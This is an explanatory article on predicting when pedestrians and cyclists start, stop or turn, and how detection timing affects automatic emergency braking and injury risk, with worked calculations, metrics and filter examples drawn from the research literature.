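# Predicting sudden starts, stops and turns of pedestrians and cyclists for automated driving

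## What is being predicted, and what does the car do with it?

Motion prediction for pedestrians and cyclists uses what sensors have recorded over the last second or so to estimate where a person on foot or on a bicycle will be during the next few seconds. An automated car needs this estimate because it plans its path in advance, and it can keep clear of a patch of road only if the plan already allows for somebody being there. Researchers call these people vulnerable road users because they have no bodywork around them. Some also count scooter riders and wheelchair users, but here the term covers only pedestrians and cyclists. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) reports that pedestrians account for 23% of the 1.19 million road deaths each year, or about 270,000 people.

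A walking person is usually easy to predict. Someone walking along a pavement at 1.4 metres per second will very probably be 1.4 metres further on a second later, so a forecast that extends the present speed and direction does well. It fails when the person starts, stops or turns. Cars change their motion too, but they are easier to anticipate. A car mostly follows a lane, its brake lights show that it is slowing, and its indicators show where it will turn, if the driver uses them. Pedestrians and cyclists often keep to no lane and carry no such lights, as Goldhammer, Köhler and colleagues (2018) point out in *Intentions of Vulnerable Road Users*, and they can hardly broadcast their plans by radio as a connected car could. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) add in *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* that body mechanics limit a person's path less than a car's mechanics limit its path, and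 that traffic and street layout strongly influence what people do next.

Cyclists cannot step sideways as pedestrians can, but they cover more ground. At the German intersection where Goldhammer and colleagues made their recordings, cyclists typically moved two to three times as fast as pedestrians. The same forecasting method had larger position errors for cyclists than for pedestrians, by 51% for starting and 79% for stopping. According to *Detecting Intentions of Vulnerable Road Users Based on Collective Intelligence* (Bieshaar, Reitberger and colleagues, 2018), either kind of road user can create a dangerous situation within a few hundred milliseconds.

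### Starting, stopping and turning

To help a computer recognise changes in motion, researchers divide motion into a small set of basic states: standing, walking, pedalling, starting, stopping and turning. These states are called movement primitives (some papers say "basic movements"), and a change from one to another is called a transition.

Goldhammer and colleagues use four states: waiting, starting, moving and stopping. They allow eight of the twelve possible transitions between them. They exclude direct transitions between waiting and moving, in either direction, because a person has to start or stop in between. The other two excluded transitions are presumably waiting to stopping, since a person at rest has no motion to lose, and moving to starting. If so, waiting can lead only to starting and moving only to stopping, while starting and stopping can each lead to any other state.

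| From | Possible next states | What it looks like at a kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Starting | She leans forward and lifts a heel |
| Starting | Moving, stopping or waiting | She walks off, or checks herself after half a step |
| Moving | Stopping | She slows down as she nears the kerb |
| Stopping | Waiting, moving or starting | She comes to rest, or sees a gap and walks on |

Goldhammer and colleagues' classifier, the program that identifies the current state, is a small neural network with one output per state. They let it learn from the recordings which states follow which instead of building in these rules.

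Researchers also have to decide when each state begins. For most of their pedestrian scenes, the same team defined a start as beginning when the head moves faster than 0.2 m/s and ending at the first speed peak after the person has passed 80% of normal walking pace. For a smaller set, they went through the video by hand and marked the instant when the heel leaves the ground. *Starting Movement Detection of Cyclists Using Smart Devices*, a 2018 study, defines the starting phase for bicycles as the time from the first visible body movement that leads to a start until the wheel first turns. A detector that reacts 0.1 seconds after the heel lifts and one that reacts 0.1 seconds after the wheel turns are therefore not equally fast, because the two events occur at different points in the movement. Comparing detection times requires knowing which event each was measured from.

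Turning complicates the scheme, since a cyclist can start and turn left at the same time. To handle this, *Cyclist Intention Detection* (Zernetsch, Reichert and colleagues, 2021) arranges the states as a tree. One classifier separates waiting from motion. Within motion, another separates turning from going straight. Turning then splits into left and right, and going straight splits into starting, stopping and moving. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of its end state. If motion has probability 0.9, going straight 0.8 and starting 0.5, then starting straight ahead has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The drawback is that a cyclist who pulls away into a left turn counts only as turning. Braking for a corner counts as moving, because "stop" covers only cyclists who slow to a halt.

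### Three meanings of "intention"

Much of this literature is called intention detection, but "intention" can mean a person's plan, a movement already under way, or a future position. Bieshaar and colleagues note that intention generally means an action somebody has planned but not yet begun, yet they use "intention detection" for recognising transitions between primitives and for forecasting the path of a point on the body, such as the head. Yao, Atkins and colleagues (2021), in *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction*, observed that earlier papers had used the word for the goal of a trajectory and had scored it by location error. They returned to the psychological sense, an inner will that produces actions.

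A plan in that sense is a state of mind, so a camera can't record it. Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, explain how a widely used dataset, PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation, filmed from a car in Toronto), estimates it instead. Human viewers watched clips and said whether the pedestrian wanted to cross, and the average of their answers became the label. By that measure, 1,285 of 1,834 pedestrians intended to cross, whereas in the labels for observed action only 499 of 1,781 crossed in front of the car. Part of the gap arises because the viewers' question did not require a crossing in front of this particular car, and part because some people want to cross but wait.

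The difference between what a pedestrian plans and what they do matters to a car. *Learning Pedestrian Actions to Ensure Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives the example of a person at a bus stop who steps onto the road to look for the bus, with no plan to cross. A system that predicted plans correctly would output "not crossing" while the person stood in the road. Conversely, someone may intend to cross but let the car go by first. Rasouli and Kotseruba trained a single model to estimate both plan and action. It got both right in 63% of samples, only the action in 22.6% and only the plan in 10.9%, so predicting one is not a substitute for predicting the other. They also found that the terms "intention prediction" and "action prediction" occur about equally often in the literature and that, with few exceptions, both mean predicting the action. Papers differ in how they name states too. Goldhammer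 and colleagues use "waiting" for standing still, while Yao and colleagues label "standing" and "waiting" separately and used annotations of intent to tell them apart.

Vinkestijn and You argue that a prediction up to two seconds ahead mostly concerns an action already begun, while a longer one concerns an action the person is still planning. In the PIE videos, four seconds before the event, 38% of the people who went on to cross were moving towards the road, against 30% of those who did not. That is a small difference, but 73% of the crossers had their head turned to the road, against 37% of the others. Most of the experiments on starts and stops predict no more than two seconds ahead. They detect movement that has already begun, so "transition" describes their subject more accurately than "intention".

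### From the sensor to the brakes

Automated cars are usually built as a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical version as perception, prediction, planning and control, each passing its result to the next. Suppose a woman standing at a kerb is about to step off as the car approaches.

The software first detects a person in the sensor data and works out where she is. Goldhammer and colleagues used two high-resolution cameras on street furniture, locating the head in both images and computing its position in space 50 times a second, to within about 3 centimetres. They followed the head because people bend the upper body slightly forward at the very beginning of setting off, so the head can give an early sign. Tracking then links detections of the same person into one track, a list of her positions over time, and keeps it separate from the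 tracks of people nearby.

Next, a classifier has to recognise the primitive. It receives the last second of the track, converted into forward and sideways speeds, and returns a score for each state, such as 0.6 for waiting and 0.4 for starting.

The next step is the trajectory forecast, which in this research usually reaches 2.5 seconds ahead. A two-stage forecast runs one specialised model per primitive and weights their results by the scores. If the model for waiting leaves her at the kerb and the model for starting puts her one metre into the road after one second, the weighted average is 0.4 metres into the road, a position that neither model predicts. Zernetsch and colleagues avoid this by forecasting a map of probabilities, which can have one peak at the kerb and another in the road.

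The planning module compares such a forecast with the car's own possible paths. The car may keep its speed, ease off, brake or steer around her, and the control layer turns the chosen path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. In an example from Bieshaar and colleagues, the car may overtake a cyclist who keeps going straight but should stay behind one who looks back and signals a left turn. Danger also depends on where the car will be, so a forecast of her position is not enough to judge it. Rasouli and Kotseruba treat this as a separate task, event risk assessment, which involves predicting how close to the middle of the car's view the person will end up.

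Very little of the delay before the car brakes comes from computing the forecast. In the system of Goldhammer and colleagues, the two-stage calculation took 70 microseconds, while finding and tracking the head in the video took up to 40 milliseconds, and the general pedestrian detector was slower still. The main delay comes from waiting for evidence, because a pedestrian's body has to move a little before any program can tell a start from a shift of weight, and the car does not brake during that wait. Good detection alone doesn't help much. Vinkestijn and You recall the self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, which in 2018 detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her but recognised the coming crash only 1.2 seconds before.

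Newer end-to-end systems train perception, prediction and planning jointly, with the final driving behaviour as the target. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a prediction module that engineers optimise by itself may produce futures the planner cannot use. Waymo, which runs driverless cars in service, describes in *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) a model in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions and another, a vision-language model, handles situations that need more interpretation. In a design of this sort, "starting, 0.4" may never appear as a separate number. No training, however, can detect a movement in data recorded before the body shows any sign of it.

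### How researchers score the predictions

The usual scores for recognising a transition are precision, recall and F1. Suppose a system watches 100 pedestrians at kerbs, 20 of whom step off. If it reports a start for 25 people and 16 of them step off, its precision is 64% (16 of 25), its recall is 80% (16 of 20), and its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 71%.

- Precision is the share of reports that are correct: 16 / 25 = 0.64. Low precision means a car that brakes for nothing.
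- Recall is the share of real starts that the system reports: 16 / 20 = 0.80. It missed four people.
- The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 = 0.71. It is high only if both are.

(The formula printed by Zernetsch and colleagues lacks the factor 2. This must be a slip, since without it no score could exceed 0.5, and theirs reach 0.99.)

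Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor measure of performance when starts are rare, because a program that never reports a start would be right for 80 of these 100 people.

Scores also depend on whether errors are counted by frame or by scene. Some studies score every video frame separately. When Goldhammer and colleagues measured how early their system recognises a start, they counted an entire scene as a false alarm if the classifier was wrong at a single time step before the start. This is far stricter. A classifier that errs at random on 1% of readings would make no errors over 200 readings, or four seconds of video, only about one time in seven. A system with an F1 of 0.95 by scene therefore performs very differently from one with an F1 of 0.95 by frame. And since a classifier reports a start once its score passes a threshold, the designer can always get earlier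 reports by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

One measure for position forecasts is the average position error, the mean straight-line distance between the forecast and the true position at a given time ahead. If three forecasts for one second ahead miss by 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 metres, the average position error is 0.6 metres. Because errors grow with time, Goldhammer and colleagues divide the average error at each time by that time and then average the results. Average errors of 0.2 metres at one second and 0.9 metres at two seconds give (0.2 + 0.45) / 2, or about 0.33 metres per second. Other papers report the average displacement error, which is the mean distance over all forecast steps, and the final displacement error, which is the distance at the last step.

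These averages can hide the large errors that matter most in traffic. Ten forecasts that each miss by 0.4 metres have the same mean error as nine that miss by 0.1 metres and one that misses by 3.1, and that one may be for the person who stepped out. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers report large errors as well as the mean. Scoring only the best of several forecasts also makes errors look smaller. On a common benchmark of walking pedestrians, Zhang and colleagues list average errors over 4.8 seconds that fell from 0.49 to 0.21 metres, but the methods produce 20 trajectories per person and the score counts only the best one, which a car cannot identify before it has to act.

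The value of such a prediction depends on four things. The first is how early the system recognises a start, stop or turn, measured from the reference event. The second is how reliable it is, meaning how few false alarms it raises and how well its stated probabilities match what people go on to do. The third is how far ahead the forecast holds, since a car at city speed needs seconds to stop. The fourth is whether fewer people get hit, which precision, recall and position error don't measure and which requires a test that includes a car.

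## How much time does a car have when someone steps out or turns?

At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres per second. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead and the car doesn't brake, it reaches her path 1.4 seconds later. This is the time to collision (TTC), the time until impact if both keep the same speed and direction. For a pedestrian crossing at a right angle, TTC is the car's distance from her path divided by its speed.

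In that time, the car has to sense and recognise what is happening, decide what to do, build up brake pressure and brake. It loses almost no speed until the brakes take hold, so every tenth of a second spent on the earlier steps leaves 1.4 metres less for braking.

### Where the time goes

A camera takes a picture about every 40 milliseconds, and a program needs several pictures to recognize a pedestrian and measure their speed. *An Open Simulation Approach to Identify Chances and Limitations* (2013), a study from BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, put this delay at 0.5 seconds for the single-camera systems of the time and 0.2 seconds for stereo cameras. If the person was already in view but standing still, the system also has to detect when they start moving. The detector described in *Early Start Intention Detection of Cyclists Using Motion History Images* (Zernetsch, Kress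 and colleagues, 2018) recognized a cyclist's start on average 0.14 seconds after the bicycle's wheel began to move.

The decision can take longer than either, because many systems wait on purpose. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car without the driver when a crash is imminent, and designers commonly let it intervene only once the driver could no longer avoid the crash. According to the BASt study, they do this because the Vienna Convention on road traffic requires drivers to stay in command of their vehicles, and because a manufacturer may be liable if a needless stop causes a rear-end crash. In the study's model, a crash counts as unavoidable when the driver can no longer stop in time or steer around the person, and the person can no longer comfortably stop short of the car.

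Steering is usually the last way a car can avoid a collision. The time needed is √(2y/a), where y is the sideways shift and a is the sideways acceleration, so it doesn't depend on the car's speed. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is heading straight for a person half a metre wide. It has to shift by 1.15 metres, which takes 0.48 seconds at 1 g and 0.63 seconds at 0.6 g, a more plausible value for an ordinary driver. A walking adult needs about 60 centimetres to stop, so if she is heading for the middle of the car, she can still stop in time until about 1.1 seconds before impact. A system that waits until the driver can no longer swerve will brake only half to two thirds of a second before impact, so faster detection doesn't help a person who is already in plain view.

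Designers can relax the rule that a car brakes only once neither it nor the cyclist can avoid a collision. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) compares a program that follows this rule with one that ignores what the cyclist might still do, and so never brakes later. A German dissertation, *Ein Beitrag zur Situationsanalyse im vorausschauenden Fußgängerschutz*, measured how quickly test subjects could change their motion. Including those limits in the model lets the car establish earlier that a collision is unavoidable, so it hits the person at a lower speed.

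The brakes then need time to act. In *The Effect of P-AEB System Parameters on the Effectiveness* (2019), Gruber, Kolk and colleagues assumed that a standard brake takes 0.2 seconds to respond, after which the deceleration rises by 24.5 m/s² every second and reaches 0.8 g in another 0.32 seconds. A steady rise has about the same effect as no braking for half that time and full braking for the other half, so this brake behaves like one that does nothing for 0.36 seconds and then brakes fully.

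In *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, Taylor (2024) measured the response times of ten production cars from model years 2019 to 2022, driven at 32 and 48 km/h towards a pedestrian dummy that walked out from behind a fence. The response time is the time from when half the dummy was visible, 1.4 to 1.8 seconds before the car would have hit it, to full braking. The median was 1.17 seconds, with a tenth of runs under 0.88 and a tenth over 1.50. In that time the cars typically slowed by only 3 km/h. In 12 of 207 runs, all with the same two cars, the system didn't brake at all.

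That is much longer than the sum of the technical delays. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) lists 170 milliseconds to sense that braking is necessary, about 50 for detection error and 200 for the brakes. It gives 700 milliseconds for a human driver to sense and respond. Taylor's figure also includes any time when the system could detect the dummy but had no reason to brake or was not allowed to. Better prediction could shorten that time.

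### From trigger time to impact speed

A car that brakes with constant deceleration a has the speed v = v0 − a·t after a time t, where v0 is its initial speed, and has covered d = v0·t − ½·a·t². Eliminating t gives

v = √(v0² − 2·a·d)

If the system triggers at a time to collision T and the brakes take a time b to build up, a car travelling at speed v0 has a distance d = v0·(T − b) left to brake in.

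Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and brakes at 8 m/s² after a build-up time of 0.2 seconds. If the system triggers at a time to collision (TTC) of 0.66 seconds, the person is 9.2 metres away. The car travels 2.8 metres before the brakes take effect, which leaves 6.4 metres for braking. Then v² = 192.9 − 2 × 8 × 6.4 ≈ 90.7, so the impact speed is 9.5 m/s, or about 34 km/h. If the system triggers 0.16 seconds earlier, the braking distance grows to 8.6 metres and the impact speed falls to 27 km/h.

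Each extra tenth of a second reduces v² by the same amount, so it reduces the impact speed v by more when v is already low. The first extra 0.16 seconds lower v by 7.5 km/h, and the next 0.16 lower it by 11 km/h. The car stops completely if T is at least b + v0/(2a), which is 0.72 seconds at 30 km/h, 1.07 at 50 and 1.42 at 70.

Suppose a person stands at the kerb, one metre from the side of the car's path, and walks out at 1.4 m/s, on course to meet the middle of the car. She gets there in 1.36 seconds, or a little more because she has to pick up speed first. By the thresholds above, a car at 30 km/h has 0.64 seconds for sensing, recognition and decision before it must brake to stop in time. At 50 km/h it has 0.29 seconds, and at 70 km/h it would have to start braking before she moved.

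### From impact speed to injury

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted injury risk curves to 202 crashes, mostly between 2015 and 2022, in which the front of a vehicle struck someone aged 16 or over. They reweighted the cases to match national statistics because crash databases over-represent severe crashes. They classified each person by their worst injury, on a scale where 2 is moderate and 3 is serious, and included deaths at every level. For a person of average age and a vehicle of average bonnet height, their formulas give the following risks in the 50 km/h example.

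| Braking triggered at a TTC of | Impact speed | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 50 km/h | 78% | 55% |
| 0.50 s | 40 km/h | 62% | 34% |
| 0.66 s | 34 km/h | 50% | 23% |
| 0.82 s | 27 km/h | 34% | 13% |
| 0.98 s | 16 km/h | 18% | 5% |
| 1.07 s | 0 | – | – |

The risk of death is about 10% at 50 km/h, between 1 and 2% at 34 and around half a percent at 27.

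The risk of serious injury also depends on the vehicle's shape. At 34 km/h it is 19% for the median passenger car in the sample, which has a bonnet edge 75 centimetres high, and 33% for the median pickup truck, at 109 centimetres. At 27 km/h the risks are almost equal, at 12% and 15%, so early braking reduces the risk more when the vehicle is tall. Monfort and Mueller's overall curves reach a given risk at speeds 20 to 40% lower than recent German ones, but their curve for ordinary cars is close to the German curve. The percentages in the table are therefore probably somewhat high for European streets, and they don't cover children.

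### The 160-millisecond claim

Papers on pedestrian prediction often justify the work on the grounds that, for a car at 50 km/h with a time to collision of 0.66 seconds, braking 0.16 seconds earlier lowers the chance of an injury that needs a hospital stay from 50% to 35%. Goldhammer and colleagues repeat this figure and credit it to *Will the pedestrian cross?* (2011), by Keller, Hermes and Gavrila. Zernetsch, Kress and colleagues cite the same paper for the looser statement that "a mere fraction of a second" considerably reduces the risk of serious injury.

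The 2011 paper is about distinguishing walking from stopping and predicting paths less than a second ahead, so it is unlikely to contain an accident analysis. The figure probably comes from SAVE-U, an EU project on protecting pedestrians and cyclists. CORDIS, the EU's research project database, lists its scope as detection, driver warning, vehicle control and active protection. According to Innovations Report's *Putting pedestrian safety in the driving seat*, the project analysed accident statistics from Volkswagen Accident Research, which worked with the Medical University of Hanover. I could not find a readable copy of the original calculation, and the papers that repeat the figure include neither its injury curve nor its braking model.

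The figure is still plausible. In the table above, which is based on crashes from a different country and decade, the same change in trigger time cuts the risk of a moderate or worse injury from 50% to 34%. Some of that agreement must be luck, since a hospital stay and a moderate injury are different outcomes. The agreement also suggests that 0.66 seconds is the later of the two trigger times, which is unclear from the claim itself. If it were the earlier one, the table would give a fall from 62% to 50%.

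Such calculations assume a car at 50 km/h whose driver does not brake, a good road surface, and a person who is still in the way when the car arrives. If the tyres allow braking at only 5 m/s², as on a wet road, braking 0.16 seconds earlier lowers the risk of moderate injury from 63% to 56%. At 70 km/h on a dry road, the risk falls from 85% to 77%. The calculations also assume that a prediction made 0.16 seconds earlier leads to braking 0.16 seconds earlier, which does not hold if the automatic emergency braking (AEB) system waits until the last moment when swerving could still avoid a collision.

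### A cyclist who swerves or turns

Suppose a cyclist rides along the edge of the road at 15 km/h and a car approaches from behind at 50 km/h. The formula uses the closing speed of 35 km/h, or 9.7 m/s, because the car only has to slow to the cyclist's pace. If the cyclist swerves in front of the car and the system triggers at a TTC of 0.66 seconds, the car hits him at a closing speed of 17 km/h. If it triggers 0.16 seconds earlier, the car doesn't hit him, because a TTC of 0.81 seconds is enough.

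A left turn across the road is worse. With the car 15 metres behind, the TTC is 1.54 seconds while the cyclist rides straight on. Once he has turned square across the lane, he has no forward speed, so the car closes at its full 50 km/h and would cover the same 15 metres in 1.08 seconds. The actual TTC is shorter still, because the gap shrinks while he turns. A system that extrapolates his current motion will overestimate the time left until the turn shows in his track. From then on, the impact speeds are the same as in the pedestrian example, 34 km/h for a trigger at 0.66 seconds and 27 km/h for one at 0.82 seconds. The injury percentages don't carry over, because Monfort and Mueller's curves cover only pedestrians.

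Cyclists also enter the car's path sooner. At 15 km/h a rider crosses a gap of 1.5 metres in 0.36 seconds, while a walker needs more than a second. But a cyclist can't stop or sidestep like a pedestrian, so the system can commit to braking earlier. For that reason, *An Open Simulation Approach to Identify Chances and Limitations* expects AEB to have even more potential for bicycles. Braking may also help by delaying the car. In the example with the trigger at 0.82 seconds, the car arrives 0.19 seconds late, and in that time a walker moves another 26 centimetres and a cyclist almost 80. That may be enough for someone to get clear of the far corner of the car, which would otherwise have hit them.

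### Replaying real crashes

Researchers reconstruct real crashes and rerun them with a simulated AEB system to see how these calculations turn out across different speeds and situations. Gruber and colleagues did this for 50 Austrian, 1,084 German and 68 Swedish crashes. Their system needed 150 milliseconds to classify a pedestrian and triggered at a TTC of 1 second. With a standard brake, it avoided 18% of the Austrian crashes, 39.5% of the German and 66.2% of the Swedish.

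The formula explains most of that spread. If braking is triggered 1 second before impact, with the equivalent of 0.36 seconds of dead time, a car braking at 0.8 g can stop in time from up to about 36 km/h. The mean initial speed was 50 km/h in the Austrian sample, which contained many severe crashes, and 31.5 km/h in the Swedish one. The percentage of crashes avoided therefore depends on the sample as much as on the system.

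They also varied the equipment. A brake that reached 1.1 g avoided 14 of the 50 Austrian crashes instead of 9, one that built up force faster avoided 11, and one that did both avoided 20. This last brake raises the speed from which the car can stop on a dry road from 36 to about 50 km/h. Widening the sensor's view from 60 to 120 degrees avoided only one more crash.

Triggering at a longer time to collision (TTC) and reducing latency both make braking start earlier, but they help in different situations. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* summarises a simulation in which both changes increased the share of pedestrian collisions avoided, whether the human driver had braked late and hard or early and gently. An earlier trigger helps whenever the person is in view that early. Lower latency helps mainly when the person has only just appeared, because otherwise the system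 has finished computing before the trigger time arrives. If someone has been standing in plain view at the kerb and then steps out, the delay in recognising that they have started moving matters instead of latency.

Jeppsson, Östling and Lubbe (2018), in *Real life safety benefits of increasing brake deceleration in car-to-pedestrian accidents*, tested whether stronger braking could replace earlier triggering. They simulated 526 German collisions with a vacuum emergency brake, which adds braking force to AEB. At mid-range strength, the brake was about as effective as a system that triggers as early as 2 seconds before the collision, without the added false alarms of triggering that early. AEB and the vacuum brake together prevented 68 to 82% of the collisions and 80 to 87% of the deaths. Most of the remaining crashes involved people who walked fast or came into view late.

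All of these are simulated, ideal systems that never miss a pedestrian, whereas one of the ten production cars Taylor tested failed to brake in almost half its runs.

### Why not brake earlier still?

Two seconds ahead, a car often can't know whether there will be a collision, although by the formula alone it should trigger at 1.5 or 2 seconds and stop every time. Wolf (2021), in *Early warning of pedestrians and cyclists*, points out that uncertainty and errors grow the earlier a system predicts, and that tracking someone's position isn't enough while they are still on the pavement. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) gives its braking function an upper limit, for example a TTC of 2 seconds, even where the car then can't stop in time, because the situation may resolve without braking.

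False braking can cause a crash behind the car. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) explains that in a line of traffic, each driver reacts some time after the one in front, and the delays add up, so a crash can occur several cars back even if the first follower stops in time. If two cars at 50 km/h brake equally hard and the second driver takes 0.7 seconds to respond, they need a gap of at least 9.7 metres to avoid a collision. Drivers may also switch the system off if it keeps braking for people who aren't a threat, which removes its protection. *How do drivers negotiate intersections with pedestrians?* (2020) describes the timing of automatic emergency braking (AEB) as a compromise between upsetting the driver by braking too early and braking too late to avoid the collision.

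When few people step out, even a low false-alarm rate can cause more unnecessary stops than necessary ones. Suppose a car passes 1,000 people standing at kerbs, and five step out in front of it. A detector that raises a false alarm for 1% of the others brakes unnecessarily about ten times, so even if it detects all five, about two-thirds of its stops are unnecessary.

The decision to brake can be written as a threshold. Let p be the probability that the person enters the car's path, B the harm that braking now would prevent, and C the harm caused by braking needlessly. Braking is worthwhile if p·B exceeds (1 − p)·C, or p > C/(B + C). If B is 49 times C, the car should brake at any probability above 2%. There is no agreed value for C, but the formula shows why the predicted probability must be accurate. With a 2% threshold, a system that outputs 10% when the true probability is 1% will brake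 when it shouldn't.

Braking gently at first also helps, because it makes C smaller. The programs in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* do this, braking at 4 m/s² at TTCs between 1.5 and 0.5 seconds and at 9 m/s² in an emergency. Suppose a car at 50 km/h starts braking gently at a TTC of 1.5 seconds because a woman at the kerb might be setting off, and its system confirms 0.7 seconds later that she is. Even if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to go from gentle to full braking at 8 m/s², the car stops 1.6 metres short of her. A car that didn't brake until her movement was confirmed would hit her at 28 km/h. If she stays where she is, the first car has slowed by about 7 km/h, which a driver behind can cope with far more easily than a full stop.

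A forecast that is too uncertain to justify emergency braking can thus still be useful. Tolksdorf (2026) extends this idea with a system that picks the least risky manoeuvre while allowing for uncertainty in the pedestrian's predicted path. In real-world tests, evasive steering avoided collisions that emergency braking alone could not.

### When the view is blocked

Some people come into view too late for any of this. In the German crash data behind the BASt model, pedestrians who emerged from behind an obstruction typically appeared about one metre from the side of the car's path. A child running at 8 km/h covers that metre in 0.45 seconds and reaches the middle of the path of a car 1.8 metres wide after 0.86 seconds.

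At 50 km/h, with the brakes of the earlier example and a detection delay of 0.5 seconds, the car hits the child at 45 km/h. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the impact speed is about 34 km/h. With no delay, the car would still hit the child at 25 km/h, and if the child met the car's near corner instead of its middle, there would be hardly any braking. Prediction could not give the car more time, because until the child appears there is no track, posture or glance to predict from. Only a slower approach or a sensor with a different viewpoint could help. At 30 km/h, the impact speed is 11 km/h with a delay of 0.2 seconds, and the car stops in time with a delay of just over 0.1 seconds.

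## How early can a start or stop be recognised from the person's track alone?

Detection time is how long before or after a reference event, such as the heel leaving the ground, a system reports that someone is starting or stopping. Studies choose different reference events. Quintero, Parra and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Path, Pose and Intention Prediction through Gaussian Process Dynamical Models*, noted that none of the earlier work they reviewed explained how to identify the moment a pedestrian starts or stops, so they wrote a rule. A start begins when the person moves one knee to set off and ends when that foot comes down. A stop begins when a foot rises for the last step and ends when it lands.

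| Study | Movement | Counted from | Recognised | Quality at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldhammer and colleagues | Pedestrian starts | Heel leaves the ground | 0.13 s after | Precision 90%, by scene |
| Quintero and colleagues | Pedestrian starts | Knee begins to move | 0.125 s after | Accuracy 80% |
| Zernetsch and colleagues | Cyclist starts | Wheel begins to turn | 0.144 s after | F1 100%, by scene |
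| Goldhammer and colleagues | Pedestrian stops | Last foot lands | 1.4 s before | Precision 90%, by scene |
| Quintero and colleagues | Pedestrian stops | Last foot lands | 0.058 s before | Accuracy 70% |

Only the figures from Goldhammer and colleagues are based on the person's track alone. Quintero and colleagues used the positions of eleven joints, and Zernetsch and colleagues used video.

The three times for starts are almost equal, but they are counted from different movements. In earlier measurements by Zernetsch and colleagues' group, cyclists' heads moved on average 0.33 seconds before the bicycle did, so the group's detector needs nearly half a second from the first head movement. For pedestrians, neither study measured the time between the first movement of the knee and the lifting of the heel.

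The two times for stops do share a reference event, but they differ by more than 1.3 seconds, mostly because the two teams define stopping differently. For Quintero and colleagues, stopping begins with the last step, which took 0.38 seconds on average in their recordings. Goldhammer and colleagues count the slowing down over several steps as stopping, so their system can report it much sooner.

The table also does not show that stops are easier to recognise than starts. Starts are timed from the heel lifting, at the beginning of the movement, and stops from the last foot landing, at the end. A system that reported both movements half a second after they began would therefore have a delay for the start and probably a lead for the stop.

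### A standing model and a walking model, side by side

The standard tool for following a moving object is the Kalman filter. It keeps an estimate of the person's position and speed, together with a figure for how uncertain that estimate is, and repeats two operations with each new measurement. It first predicts where the person should be now, given the last estimate. Then it corrects the prediction:

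new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 3 centimetres and the measurement one of 6, K = P / (P + R) = 9 / (9 + 36) = 0.2. When the measurement lies 10 centimetres ahead of the prediction, the filter moves its estimate by only 2 centimetres and treats the other 8 as noise.

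A single filter assumes one kind of motion. The interacting multiple model filter, or IMM, runs several at once. Kooij, Schneider and colleagues (2014), in *Context-Based Pedestrian Path Prediction*, describe a close relative with two models for a pedestrian approaching a kerb:

- standing: position now = previous position + noise
- walking: position now = previous position + walking speed × time step + noise

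With every new measurement, a filter of this kind goes through the following steps.

1. Each model predicts the next position. The program also allows for a small chance that the person has just changed from standing to walking or back.
2. The program compares both predictions with the measured position. It multiplies each model's probability by how likely the measurement was under that model, then rescales the two so that they add up to 1.
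3. It merges the estimates. Without this step the number of possible histories would double each time, to 1,024 after ten measurements.

The system then reports a start when the probability of the walking model rises above a threshold, and a stop when it falls below one. Researchers still use the method. *IMM-MOT* (2025) uses it to track road users of all kinds, with four models that combine constant speed, constant acceleration and constant rate of turn.

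### Why the filter is late

As Kooij and colleagues explain, the filter can only detect a switch after enough measurements have contradicted the model that has fitted so far. A small calculation shows how long this can take. Suppose a woman stands still and then accelerates at 2 m/s² until she reaches 1.4 m/s. A sensor measures her position every 0.1 seconds. The standing model predicts that she has not moved since the last measurement, and the walking model predicts 14 centimetres. Both predictions have a spread (standard deviation) of 5 centimetres, and the chance of a switch is 1% per step. If she has moved d centimetres, the measurement multiplies the odds of walking by

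exp[(d² − (d − 14)²) / (2 × 5²)]

| Time since she began to move | Moved in the last 0.1 s | Probability of walking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1 cm | 0.04% |
| 0.2 s | 3 cm | 0.1% |
| 0.3 s | 5 cm | 0.4% |
| 0.4 s | 7 cm | 1.4% |
| 0.5 s | 9 cm | 7% |
| 0.6 s | 11 cm | 44% |
| 0.7 s | 13 cm | 96% |

For the first 0.3 seconds the measurements fit standing better than walking, although she is already moving. They fit walking better only once she exceeds half her walking speed, and the filter then needs more measurements to outweigh the high probability it had given to standing. By the time it rates walking as more likely, she has covered between 36 and 49 centimetres. Real filters do better than this crude example because they measure more often and estimate her speed from the track, but the difficulty remains because neither model describes a person who is speeding up.

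The same thing happens in reverse when somebody stops. Kooij and colleagues filmed from a car as four men approached a kerb, 58 times in total. Before the team added information about the kerb and the pedestrian's gaze, the filter on average rated standing as more likely than walking only after the man had reached the kerb. In a few recordings it switched to standing too soon because measurement noise looked like slowing down.

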